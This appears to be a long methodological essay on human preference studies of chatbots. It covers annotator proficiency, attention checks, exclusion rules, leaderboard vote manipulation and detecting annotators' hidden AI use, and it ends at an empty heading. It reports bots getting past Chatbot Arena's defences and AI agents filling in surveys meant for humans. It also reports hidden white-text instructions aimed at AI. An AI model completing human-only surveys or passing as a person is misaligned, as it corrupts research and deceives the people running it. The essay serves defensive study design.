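The Common European Framework of Reference describes six levels, from A1 for beginners to C2 for mastery. Reporting an annotator's level is more informative than reporting their first language because the level describes what they can do now. But readers often cannot tell where the level came from. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three postgraduate annotators as having C2 English but mentions no certificate or test.

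Self-ratings have some value. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth et al., 2026) cites earlier research that they generally approximate actual skill. The study's own annotators, most of whom were not native speakers, rated their English reading at 5.71 out of 6 on average. They gave these ratings after joining the study, so they had little to gain by exaggerating, unlike a crowdworker who needs a high rating to get in. However, they all chose 5 or 6, so the ratings could hardly separate stronger readers from weaker ones.

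Certificates provide a measured score in place of a self-assessment. Yoo and colleagues, for example, counted learners of English as advanced if they scored at least 110 on the TOEFL, but let beginners report their own level because they may never have taken an official exam. However, a high score on an academic English exam does not show that someone would notice an odd phrase in a letter of condolence, and few native speakers hold a certificate.

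A test that mirrors the task gives more direct evidence, but passing it does not guarantee good work. Deng and colleagues required crowdworkers to pass an English test based on the study's two tasks, which were to decide whether a summary contained a given fact and whether a passage from a novel supported a sentence in the summary. The majority verdict of three workers matched the experts' labels 86.8% of the time on the first task but only 67.8% on the second, where random guessing would have matched 50%. Poor English may not have been the problem, since the passages ran to about 3,000 words and a person who can check one sentence carefully in a test may not keep doing so for pay.

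An interview is the hardest evidence to fake, because the candidate has to respond on the spot. It is most useful if the candidate reads two answers and explains which is better, which tests reading as well as speech. But interviewing each of the example study's 45 recruits for half an hour would take more than 22 hours, and an interviewer may favour people who speak the way the interviewer does.

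### MENLO's annotators in 47 language varieties

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project, combined several of these methods. It aimed to measure how close chatbots' answers come to a native speaker's in 47 language varieties. It counts Mexican and European Spanish as separate varieties, and does the same for Urdu in its own script and Urdu in Latin letters.

Annotators saw two answers to each of 6,423 prompts, in random order, and graded both from 1 to 5. Depending on the prompt, they graded fluency, tone, how well the tone suited the local culture, or the accuracy of local facts. The researchers inferred preferences from the grades, so an answer graded 4 counted as preferred to one graded 3.

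An outside vendor supplied three annotators per language variety, after checks on their identity and location, and certified their fluency. That would total 141 people, but Whitehouse and colleagues report between 429 and 530 annotators for each of the four qualities. Most likely, at least three people judged each pair, drawn from a larger pool.

The annotators also took practice tests with a pass mark of 80%, but the examples were in English. Such a test can show whether someone understands the guidelines, but not whether they notice when Thai sounds unnatural. It may also exclude people who judge Thai well but know little English. The project relied on the vendor's certificate as evidence of language proficiency.

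Whitehouse and colleagues also chose an expert in each of 43 languages after a 30-minute interview. The experts gave the vendor annotators feedback and graded some of the answers themselves. When testing automatic judges, the researchers used the expert's grade as the reference wherever there was one.

Whitehouse and colleagues found discrepancies, severe errors and blind spots when they compared the two groups, but they give no figures. Readers therefore cannot tell how often certified annotators made mistakes, or how much better an interview works than a certificate. The experts had also received training, so the interview was not the only difference between the groups.

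Agreement alone would not have revealed these problems. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.84, which is very high for this kind of work. But about a fifth of the pairs of grades for the same answer differed by at least two points, easily enough to reverse a preference.

Fluent people can disagree too. In a pilot in five languages that the researchers spoke, they struggled to agree on whether an answer's tone suited the local culture. They then revised the prompts, guidelines and annotation tool. In the full study, the share of grades within one point of each other rose from 75% to 84% across those languages, although it fell from 79% to 71% in Italian. The annotators had also changed, so better instructions may not explain the whole rise. Still, a team with low agreement should check its guidelines before blaming its annotators' language skills.

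### Native speakers and proficient learners

Many studies admit only native speakers. This rule is easiest to justify when annotators judge fluency. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026), the top fluency score is for text that reads "as if written by a proficient native speaker", a standard that a learner would find hard to apply. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese compared chatbots' answers, because subtle cues in the language can affect how good an answer seems. But with only one annotator per language, the study could not distinguish the effect of native knowledge from the annotator's personal taste.

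Whitehouse and colleagues found further evidence that naturalness is hard to judge. They trained a model to sound more native by rewarding it with an automatic judge's scores, then compared it with the original in ten languages. The trained model's win rate was 60% with human raters and 80% with a different automatic judge, counting ties as half a win. The researchers suspect that automatic judges reward an exaggerated version of native style. If so, someone who knows a language mainly from textbooks might make a similar mistake.

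The best evidence against the rule comes from tasks with correct answers. Yoo and colleagues recruited 36 learners of English, Korean and Indonesian, from beginner to advanced, and gave them a dictionary or a machine translation. The learners decided whether reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another, marked names in a text, and found answers to questions in a paragraph.

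| | Native speakers | Learners |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 | 8.53 | 7.48 |
| Minutes per 10 questions | 4.07 | 6.68 |
| Errors in 120 questions after majority voting | 19 | 21.5 |

Intermediate learners were about as accurate as advanced ones, while beginners tended to fail on complex questions. Learners with a dictionary did better than those with a translation (7.72 against 7.31). At the same hourly wage, each correct answer from a learner would cost almost twice as much as one from a native speaker.

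None of these tasks required learners to judge which text sounded better. Majority voting worked because the learners often made different mistakes, and it would not help if they all missed the same unnatural phrase. Culturally nuanced expressions were among the main reasons they failed at reading paragraphs, and they would probably miss such details when judging style too.

The more recent study by Riedler and colleagues is weaker evidence because it had no native speakers for comparison. Its 21 annotators decided whether a sentence or an image supported a statement, and explained each decision in a sentence. The explanations show that some disagreements were reasonable. Annotators disagreed, for example, about whether "the dog is happy" had to be true of a dog playing with a football. A team running a preference study can also ask for short explanations in a pilot, because they often reveal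 whether an annotator misread an answer or just preferred the other one.

Being a native speaker does not guarantee good judgement. Hartmann's students, who spoke English as a second language, outscored native crowdworkers on English pronouns. *Bangla Key2Text* (2026) required even native speakers of Bangla to score above 90% on hidden control items.

Accepting only native speakers is a sensible default for judging fluency and idiom, though a team could admit anyone who passes a good test of both. When annotators judge correctness, the rule excludes capable people for little benefit. In a study of what users like, it can produce a wrong result, since many people use English chatbots in their second language and may prefer plainer wording. The rule is also impractical for some languages. Yoo and colleagues point out that Irish, for example, has about 73,000 daily speakers but more than a million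 learners.

### When "English" is too broad

A native speaker of one variety of a language may be a poor judge of another. MENLO's guidelines tell annotators to mark down responses that use the wrong regional word, such as "lift" where local people say "elevator". A British and an American annotator could therefore disagree even if both applied the rule correctly.

The problem is greater for dialects with their own grammar. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that use African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They had three language models rewrite the chatbot's lines in 100 conversations, from settings such as customer service and healthcare, with a little, some or a lot of AAVE. One rewritten line begins "Look here, I done checked". An annotator who speaks only standard English might mark this as an error, although it follows AAVE grammar.

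The raters were 12 university students who speak AAVE in their daily lives. Finch, Paek and colleagues mention no dialect test, so they seem to have relied on what the students told them. But the students noticed things that many other English speakers would miss. For example, the models were instructed to sound like a middle-aged woman, but raters commented that most sounded like a young man.

On average, the students preferred the chatbot that used standard English. The more AAVE a chatbot used, the less they tended to trust it and the less comfortable they felt talking to it. Speaking a dialect therefore doesn't mean wanting a chatbot to speak it. A team that screened out dialect speakers for disliking the AAVE versions would have removed the main finding.

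The result may not hold for AAVE speakers in general. The researchers acknowledge that students are only part of that community, which varies by age, region and education. Agreement was low, between 0.11 and 0.36, and students who liked the idea of AAVE chatbots beforehand gave quite different ratings from those who did not. More than half of the 95 conversations in the final data had only one rater. A larger study should record people's variety of English and their opinion of such chatbots, but select participants only by their variety of English.

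### A test for the example study

The example study's consent form already includes a ten-minute test, which is enough time for 20 short items at about 30 seconds each. The team can build these items from prompts and answers that it collected but will not use in the main study, so that the items resemble the real task and nobody sees the same text twice.

Yoo and colleagues' test is a useful template. Ten of its 15 questions asked about the meaning of words in the texts participants were about to annotate. On average, beginners got 7.3 of those ten right, intermediate learners 8.9 and advanced learners 9.3. Vocabulary questions can therefore screen out beginners, but they barely separate intermediate learners from advanced ones. A test for annotators who will judge fluency also needs a separate part on whether they can recognize natural phrasing.

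The team writes twenty items, ten on comprehension and ten on natural phrasing. In the comprehension items, the candidate identifies either what the user in a prompt wants or which version of a sentence contradicts the rest of the answer. In the phrasing items, the candidate picks the most natural of three grammatical versions of a sentence. For a letter of condolence, the choices might be "I'm so sorry for your loss", "I have much sorrow about your loss" and "Your loss makes me very sorry". With three choices per item, a person who guesses has a 0.3% chance of getting at least eight of ten right. With two choices, the chance would be 5%.

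Before recruiting for the main study, the team tries the test on 20 people whose fluency it has checked in interviews and 20 intermediate learners. At $2.67 per person, this pilot costs about $107. The fluent group should include speakers of every variety the chatbot's users speak. If fluent people disagree about an item, the team should drop it, because it probably tests taste or dialect.

The pilot also shows where to set the pass mark. Suppose fluent readers get 95% of the naturalness items right and intermediate learners get 70%. If each item is independent of the others, these shares of each group would pass:

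| Pass mark out of 10 | Fluent readers who pass | Intermediate learners who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.9% | 65% |
| 8 | 99% | 38% |
| 9 | 91% | 15% |
| 10 | 60% | 3% |

A very strict pass mark rejects many good annotators over one or two mistakes. *Bangla Key2Text* required a score above 90% on 20 control items, which means at least 19 correct answers. Someone who answers correctly 95% of the time would fail about one attempt in four.

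Different claims need different marks:

- To judge correctness, annotators need eight of the ten comprehension items and can use a dictionary in the main study. Their score on naturalness does not matter.
- To judge fluency, they need the same comprehension score and nine of the ten naturalness items.
- To say which answer they prefer, as in the example study, they need only the comprehension score. How natural an answer sounds to them is part of their preference, even if a native speaker would hear it differently.

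In the last case, the team should record each annotator's first language and variety to check whether native and second-language speakers prefer different models. It should also fix the pass marks before it sees any votes from the main study, because otherwise it could choose marks that put its favourite model ahead.

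## Checking attention and undisclosed use of AI

An annotator who passes a language test may still stop reading halfway through the study or have a chatbot choose the answers, so research teams also put checks in the main task. Most of these checks predate chatbots that can answer survey questions, so they are much better at catching people who click without reading than at catching people who use AI.

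### Instructed answers and gold pairs

The simplest attention check is an instructed answer, where one screen includes an instruction to ignore the two answers and press "tie". A person who clicks at random among three buttons passes a third of the time. If a team requires annotators to pass all three of three such checks, it lets through one random clicker in 27, or 3.7%, but it also rejects 14% of careful annotators if they fail 5% of such checks.

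An attention-check instruction such as "press tie" belongs in the study's own text, above the pair of replies. If it appears in the middle of a chatbot's reply, a careful annotator may take it for the model's mistake and vote against that reply. Even with the instruction placed correctly, passing the check shows only that the annotator read it. Experienced crowdworkers can learn to look for the odd sentence and skim the rest.

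Gold pairs are closer to the real work. The team takes a pair it will not use in the study and spoils one answer, for example by changing a date or cutting the last step of a recipe, then hides the pair among the ordinary ones. If annotators choose between two answers, ten gold pairs let through these shares of them:

| Pass mark out of 10 | Clicks at random (right 50% of the time) | Reads half the pairs (right 70%) | Careful (right 90%) |
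|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17% | 65% | 99% |
| 8 | 5.5% | 38% | 93% |
| 9 | 1.1% | 15% | 74% |

Suppose 20 of 100 recruits click at random and the other 80 are careful. With a pass mark of eight, about one random clicker and 74 careful annotators remain. The share of random clickers falls from 20% to 1.5%, but the check also removes six careful people. The table also shows that gold pairs are poor at removing people who read only some of the time.

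The team must be able to verify that the spoiled answer in each gold pair is worse, and must vary how the pairs look. If the better answer is always longer, an annotator who picks the longer answer every time scores ten out of ten. The same annotator would score five and fail if the better answer were longer in five pairs and shorter in the other five.

At $1.60 a pair, ten gold pairs add $480 to the $1,440 that the example team pays for its 900 votes. The same money would buy a third more ordinary votes. By the earlier formula, 1/(1 − q)², those extra votes would make up for random clicking as long as it accounts for less than about 13% of the votes. On a platform with few careless workers, a handful of gold pairs and a larger sample may therefore be the better choice. However, extra votes would not correct for an annotator who always picks the longer answer.

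Some studies need to test annotators' knowledge as well as their attention. Mondal, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Talk Doesn't Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!*, asked people to judge how well videos explained scientific papers. Annotators first had to correctly answer at least seven of ten four-choice questions about the background to each paper, but not about the paper's own contribution. A person who guesses would pass 0.4% of the time.

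### Repeated pairs, reading times and written reasons

A team can show an annotator the same pair twice, far apart in the session and with the sides swapped. This check needs no correct answer, so it suits questions of taste. If the team repeats five pairs and requires the same verdict on at least four, an annotator who chooses randomly between the two answers passes 19% of the time. One who keeps their verdict 90% of the time, roughly as the annotators in *PARIKSHA* did, passes 92% of the time. An annotator who always clicks left fails, because swapping the sides reverses their verdict on every pair.

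Repeating a pair with the two answers swapped does not catch an annotator who always picks the longer answer, because that annotator picks the same answer both times. The check may also fail a careful annotator who finds the two answers equally good and chooses differently the second time. The team can reduce these mistaken failures by repeating only pairs that people in a pilot found easy to decide.

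The team can use reading times to identify annotators who vote too fast to have read the answers. If a prompt and its two answers come to 600 words, someone who reads 250 words a minute needs about two and a half minutes. Voting after 40 seconds would mean reading 900 words a minute, which hardly anyone can do with understanding. But a quick vote can be reasonable, for example when an answer is in the wrong language, so the team should look at an annotator's median time over the session instead of excluding people for single fast votes.

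A long reading time is weak evidence of attention, since the annotator may have taken a break or had another task open, as in Karpinska and colleagues' study. Disabling a button for 40 seconds doesn't ensure that annotators spend that time reading.

Zhao and colleagues suggest asking voters to explain their choices, which may make careless people think harder or abstain, and gives researchers reasons they can use to filter votes. A reason such as "A forgot that the user is vegetarian" shows that the annotator read the answer, while "A is clearer and more detailed" would fit almost any pair. If writing a reason takes a minute, asking for one on all 30 pairs would cost the example team $240. Asking on five pairs would cost $40, and annotators who don't know which five will require a reason have to read all 30. Asking for reasons may also push people towards the choice that is easiest to explain,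 so a team that wants first impressions should ask only after the vote and not let annotators change it.

### Attention over a whole session

People who are careful at the start of a session may not be careful at the end. Tasks of 30 pairs are not unusual. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) gave 30 to each group of three Mechanical Turk workers. With short answers that take two minutes a pair, 30 ordinary pairs and ten gold pairs take 80 minutes. At six minutes a pair, the estimate for the example study, they take four hours. That is an hour longer than the time stated in the draft consent form, so the team would have to change the form and pay each annotator another $16, or use fewer gold pairs.

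If an annotator reads carefully for the first half of the session and clicks at random for the second, the placement of the gold pairs affects whether they pass. With all ten pairs in the first half, this annotator has a 93% chance of getting at least eight right. With five in each half, the chance falls to 36%. Also requiring four right out of the last five lowers it to 17%. For someone who stays careful throughout, that added requirement lowers the chance of passing only from 93% to 89%. Spreading the checks through to the end of the session requires no extra checks and works better than raising the pass mark.

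Some teams will want fewer checks. If checks make up 5 to 10% of the items, an annotator with 30 pairs sees only two or three. That is too few to judge one person. Someone who clicks at random gets all three gold pairs right 12.5% of the time, and a careful annotator misses at least one 27% of the time. But three checks for each of 30 annotators give the team 90 results, enough to estimate roughly how attentive the group is.

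The example team could reduce tiredness with breaks, splitting its four hours into four sittings of ten pairs each and allowing at most two sittings a day. A daily cap has to be low to help. The ELOQUENT dataset's cap of 30 tasks a day still allowed five to seven and a half hours of work.

With several sittings, some people will also drop out. If they leave because they find the answers too long, the remaining votes will come disproportionately from people who like long answers. The team should pay for each sitting separately and keep the votes of people who leave early, if they passed the checks up to that point.

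Each annotator should also see the pairs in a different random order. Otherwise, everyone reaches the same prompts when they are tired, and the results for those prompts are worse. Random order also lets the team compare early votes with late ones. With five gold pairs in each half, 30 annotators give 150 answers per half, which is usually enough to notice if accuracy drops from 90% to 80%.

### Exclusion rules and honest dissent

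After collecting the votes, a team may want to drop annotators until the rest agree. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, where they asked Mechanical Turk workers how long the author of a tweet would stay in the city the tweet came from. They admitted only workers with approval rates above 95% and required at least five seconds per task, but about 30% of the annotations failed basic checks or looked like random clicking.

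For each batch, Yu and colleagues then used a program that estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of everyone's answers. They removed the worker with the lowest score, recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, and repeated this until alpha reached 0.6. The final alpha averaged 0.68. This process left an average of 2.5 of the original five annotations per tweet.

The final alpha of 0.68 is hard to interpret because the procedure could not stop until alpha was high. It measures agreement among the workers who remained, and gives little evidence of how well a new group would agree on the same tweets. It also does not show which labels were right. Yu and colleagues had language models label the tweets too, and the combined human label matched the models' combined label on only 36% of them. The models' labels may have been wrong, but a reader who saw only the alpha would not expect so much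 disagreement.

This method is easier to defend for tweets, where a worker who disagrees with everyone else is probably wrong, than for preferences.

Suppose ten careful annotators compare two models, and A gives the shorter answer in 60% of the pairs. Seven annotators always prefer the longer answer and three always prefer the shorter one. A's win rate is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46%, and alpha is only about 0.06. If the annotators who agree least with the group are removed until alpha reaches 0.6, all three who prefer short answers are removed. Alpha is then exactly 1, and A's win rate is 40%. Removing three careful annotators has increased B's lead from 8 points to 20.

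The team can avoid this by excluding people only for their performance on the checks, never for their votes on the study's own pairs. As with the language test's pass marks, it should write down the exclusion rule before seeing any votes, because changing a pass mark or time limit slightly changes the win rate.

For the example study, the team could exclude anyone who gets fewer than eight of the ten gold pairs right, gets fewer than four of the last five right, or takes a median of less than 40 seconds a pair. The team should also decide beforehand whether to replace the people it excludes. It should calculate the win rate with and without them, because if the exclusions change the winner, the result depends on the rule as much as on the models.

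### Votes on public leaderboards

A public voting site has less control. Zhao and colleagues found that making 10% of votes random could move a model five places on Chatbot Arena. They also recalculated the rankings as if someone had cast 10% of the votes to promote one model. The three models they tried this with rose from 21st to 17th place, from 39th to 28th and from 36th to 29th.

Votes meant to manipulate a ranking do more harm than random ones because they all push it in the same direction. If a model wins 45% of honest votes, but 10% of all votes come from people who always choose it, its win rate becomes 0.9 × 45% + 10% = 50.5%. The same share of random votes would raise it only to 45.5%. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that roughly a thousand votes could alter a simulated version of the leaderboard if it had no defences.

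In 2024, Chatbot Arena used commercial tools to detect automated visitors, limited daily votes from each network address, and compared each user's votes with past patterns. Zhao and colleagues still got automated votes through on the live site that October. They ran 100 queries and always voted for a tie to avoid favouring any model. The site has since tightened its filters, and the test does not show that anyone has manipulated the rankings.

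Those defences are mainly for detecting automated programs and do less about careless people. Zhao and colleagues note that nobody knows what share of Arena's visitors vote carelessly. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that gold pairs and repeated pairs don't fit a site where visitors write their own prompts.

Cai and Li propose estimating attentiveness from the votes themselves. They pair a stronger model with a weaker one and assume that a user chooses the stronger model's answer with probability

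1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

where μ is how often fully attentive people choose it, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin flips to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.6, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 60% of the time and a half-attentive one 55%. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies among all users, then uses each person's record to estimate their own.

The votes alone are not enough to estimate both μ and attentiveness. A 60% share for the stronger model could mean that μ is 0.6 and everyone is attentive, or that μ is 1 and attentiveness is 0.2. Cai and Li therefore suggest estimating μ from expert judgments of a few dozen comparisons.

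The method also needs many votes per person. When μ is 0.6, it takes about 265 votes to tell a fully attentive user from a random clicker with a 5% chance of error in either direction, but an annotator in the example study casts only 30. If the stronger model wins 80% of the time, 25 votes are enough, but such lopsided pairs are close to gold pairs.

A more basic objection is that someone who honestly prefers the weaker model looks inattentive. Cai and Li want clean data for training models, and losing some unusual users may be acceptable for that purpose. But a study of which model people prefer would assume part of its answer by excluding them. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which also develops a statistical model of annotators, describes the underlying difficulty that preferences usually have no true label. Judging annotators by the performance of a model trained on their votes is also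 difficult, because that performance reflects all the annotators' work together and is known only after training.

### How many annotators use AI

The first measurements came from writing tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, June 2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and trained a program to recognise ChatGPT's summaries. They estimated that workers had used AI for 33 to 46% of the 46 summaries. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, July 2023) repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific and found a rate of about one third.

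More recent figures vary widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use if people repeatedly pasted text from elsewhere or admitted to using AI.

| Source | Platform and date | Task | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summary | 33–46% |
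| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | Summary | 33–35% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, summer 2025 | Survey | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, summer 2025 | Survey | 84% |
| Prolific | Prolific, January 2026 | All studies | 0.8% |

The share on Prolific may have dropped from a third to 8% because the tasks differed, not because workers became more honest. Summarising a medical abstract is much more tedious than giving an opinion on drones. The 8% is also only four people out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be between 2% and 19%. The 0.8% figure comes from the company's own audit and counts responses, not people.

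Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that compared 13 survey companies. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The lead researcher, Andrew Gordon of Prolific, thinks most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts, because they were much lower in quality than the answers chatbots gave to the same survey.

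None of these tasks was a pairwise vote. Annotators who only vote don't need AI to write for them, but they can still use it to avoid reading, which saves a lot of time when each pair takes six minutes. The existing rates are therefore a poor guide to how common undisclosed AI use is in preference studies.

### Why attention checks don't catch AI

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an automated survey respondent in 2025. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human, according to the abstract reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* cites his work as part of the evidence that AI passes about 99.8% of standard attention checks.

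In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood and others confuse three things: people who use AI to help with their answers, AI agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that run their own accounts on a survey platform. Passing one survey's checks does not show that an agent could also pass a platform's identity checks and build a believable history over many studies. They also complain that Westwood did not release his code. One of the five critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

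The distinction is useful, but it gives little reassurance to a team running a preference study. The easiest way to cheat is for a real person with a verified account and a good record to ask a chatbot which answer is better, and identity checks do nothing to prevent this.

Attention checks can still catch some people who use AI, but an annotator who uses it for every pair would pass. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of the suspected AI users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Chatbots could answer the question easily, so the suspected users who got it wrong probably used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

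AI votes also affect the result differently from random clicks. If a share a of the votes comes from a chatbot, the observed win rate is

(1 − a) × (people's win rate) + a × (the chatbot's win rate).

Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, but the chatbot picks A only 30% of the time. If a quarter of the votes come from the chatbot, A's win rate is 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 48.75%, and B appears to be ahead.

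Agreement between annotators will not reveal undisclosed use of AI. In *TaP* (2025), several language models judged the same 300 pairs of answers and agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the agreement among human annotators. A team that removes annotators until agreement is high enough may therefore keep those who used AI and lose those who did the work themselves.

AI votes seem to stand out from human ones in some tasks but not others. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, tested whether a language model could pass statistically for another human annotator. It could in a set of film ratings but not in one of political fact-checks. Most preference studies, like film ratings, depend on taste, so AI votes may be hard to detect in them too.

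### Asking annotators not to use AI

Asking people not to use AI helps a little. In a second study of 720 people on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues tested every combination of three kinds of request and three levels of obstacles to using AI. They estimated AI use at 27.6% with no request and no obstacles, and at 24.0% with an explicit request not to use it. When they also showed the text as an image, which made it harder to copy, the estimate fell to 15.9%. An indirect request to summarise the text "in your own words" had no clear effect.

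On Prolific, Xu and Malkin told one group that they needed real people's opinions and asked them to agree not to use AI. Suspected use fell from 8% to zero, but with only 50 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Doubling the length of the survey to ten minutes did not increase suspected use, which was 2% in the longer version. Both versions were far shorter than the three or four hours of the example study.

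Making it harder for participants to use AI has drawbacks. People who rely on screen readers cannot read text shown as an image. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk but still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that a team that prevents copying can no longer use it as a sign of AI use.

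The team can also ask people afterwards whether they used AI, and promise that the answer will not affect their pay, but most who did will not admit it. Of the 31 people Veselovsky and colleagues identified as AI users by their most reliable signs, 11 admitted it. All of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants denied using AI, including those with suspicious records.

AI agents were more forthcoming. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three commercial agents, which can operate a web browser on their own, to fill in their survey. Google's Gemini refused in all 90 attempts. Anthropic's Claude completed it 35 times and correctly identified itself in 33, while Perplexity's agent identified itself as AI in 27 of 28. When the survey asked for human answers only, Claude refused all 30 times and Perplexity's agent completed it seven times out of 30. Agents have changed quickly since then, but a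 request for human answers and a question about AI take almost no effort to add, so there is little reason to leave them out.

Some teams may do better to allow AI openly. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators could use language models to check facts and fill gaps in their knowledge. They produced better preference data than people working without such help, especially for objective tasks such as mathematics and coding. Allowing AI suits a study of correctness, provided that annotators record how they used it, but a study of what people like is meant to measure their own opinions rather than a chatbot's.

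### What detection tools can see

Prolific offers researchers two automated checks. One looks for signs that a person is using AI to write free-text answers. It analyses behaviour, such as pasting text or switching between browser tabs, rather than the wording of the answers. The other looks for signs that a program is completing the study, and covers every type of question. Prolific advises against using the free-text check when participants have to look things up, because switching tabs is then part of the work. That check would therefore be unsuitable for a study in which annotators fact-check chatbots' answers.

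The company reports that in testing, 98.7% of the responses its text check flagged really involved AI (its precision). The check caught 78.9% of the responses that involved AI (its recall) and classified 88.4% of all responses correctly. The share of honest responses it wrongly flagged follows from these figures. If p is the share of test responses that involved AI, the check missed 0.211p and wrongly flagged 0.789p × 0.013/0.987, or about 0.0104p. These errors make up 11.6% of all responses, so p is about 0.52, and the check wrongly flagged about 1.1% of the honest responses.

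That rate is low, but the precision of 98.7% applies only where about half the responses involve AI. If 1% do, 10,000 responses would include 100 that involve AI, and the check would catch 79 of them. It would also flag about 113 of the 9,900 honest responses, so most of its flags would be wrong.

There is little independent evidence. In the study that Retraction Watch describes, Prolific's tool recognised all 125 surveys that AI had completed and flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. With only 124 surveys, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%, which is more than the share of responses that the tool flagged at most of the companies. Westwood, who declined to take part in that study, objects that outsiders cannot verify its claims because Prolific has not let them test the tool.

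Xu and Malkin looked at similar signals without Prolific's tool. Copying and pasting was a useful signal, but switching tabs was unreliable on its own because people do it for many other reasons. Two researchers also read the answers and guessed which ones came from AI, and their guesses matched the behavioral records fairly well. Of the people they suspected, 80% also had suspicious records, but they suspected six people without suspicious records and accepted 11 with them. Xu and Malkin could not know for certain who had used AI, so these figures show only how far the two methods agree.

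Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, knew which responses came from AI because they generated those responses themselves. They took real answers to three surveys from before chatbots were common and had AI agents imitate individual respondents. Existing text detectors did little better than chance. When set to wrongly flag 5% of real people, the best detectors caught 12% of the agents. A new method that uses patterns across all of a person's answers, such as how much they vary in length, caught 28%.

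That method needs several free-text answers from each person and performs worse with fewer answers, but a pairwise vote contains no text. Clicks also reveal little. Suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey clicked about as often as other people (72 times against 69 on average). Their median time was longer, at about ten minutes compared with six, but this difference was not statistically significant. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pair has nothing to paste back into the study, because the answer is a single click.

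If annotators explained a few of their choices in writing, the detection tools would have some text to check. Recording what annotators type and copy would also help, but it raises its own privacy questions.

The team could also ask popular chatbots to judge the same pairs and look for annotators who agree with one of them suspiciously often. If an honest annotator agrees with a chatbot on 75% of pairs and someone who copies it agrees on 95%, flagging anyone who agrees on at least 27 of 30 pairs would catch 94% of the copiers and wrongly flag 4% of the honest annotators. However, the team would have to guess which chatbot people used, and each additional chatbot it tried would produce more false alarms.

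A comparison group is safer because the team does not have to accuse anyone. Some annotators, chosen at random, could vote in a supervised room without access to a chatbot. If the win rate from their votes differs clearly from the win rate among people working at home, something is wrong with one of the groups. The supervised group has to be large, since detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes about 515 independent votes from each group.

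### The cost of a false accusation

The fewer people use AI, the more of the accusations will be false. Suppose that eight of 100 annotators use it, the share that Xu and Malkin suspected on Prolific. The published error rates would then lead to these results:

| Detection method | AI users caught | Honest people flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing text detectors, as tested by Wang and colleagues | 1.0 | 4.6 | 83% |
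| New method of Wang and colleagues | 2.2 | 4.6 | 67% |
| Prolific's text check | 6.3 | 1.1 | 14% |

The comparison favors Prolific's check, because Wang and colleagues tested agents that imitate real people, which are much harder to detect than a person who pastes in an answer. Prolific's figures are also for single responses. If the check were applied to five written reasons per annotator and its errors were independent, it would flag about 5.6% of honest annotators at least once.

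False accusations can lead a team to reject honest work, and they may repeatedly affect the same kinds of people. Prolific warns that typing-speed checks can flag fast typists and people who work from notes. It also advises against hiding instructions for AI in white text on a white background, because people who use dark mode or assistive technology may see them. Xu and Malkin did not try this method but thought it worth considering because it takes so little effort.

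Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes a researcher who found that apparent bots were often people in other countries who knew little English and wanted to earn money from surveys. They may have lied about where they live, and their votes are of no use to a study in English, but a language test is a better way to handle them than accusing them of using AI.

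Prolific says researchers can use its advice on preventing AI use to help decide whose data to leave out, but that the advice alone is not a reason to reject someone's work. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including the people they suspected, and the example team's consent form promises to do the same. The team can calculate the win rate with and without the suspicious votes. If the winner changes, it should collect new votes on the affected pairs under supervision, because no detection tool is accurate enough to show which result is right.

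## Keeping data confidential

A careless preference study can harm its annotators, the people who wrote the prompts, and the company developing the model. The team's files show how each annotator voted and how attentively they read. The prompts may contain private details about their writers, and the answers may come from an unreleased model. Protecting one group can mean intruding on another, for example when a company records annotators' screens to keep its new model secret.

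### Protecting annotators' identities

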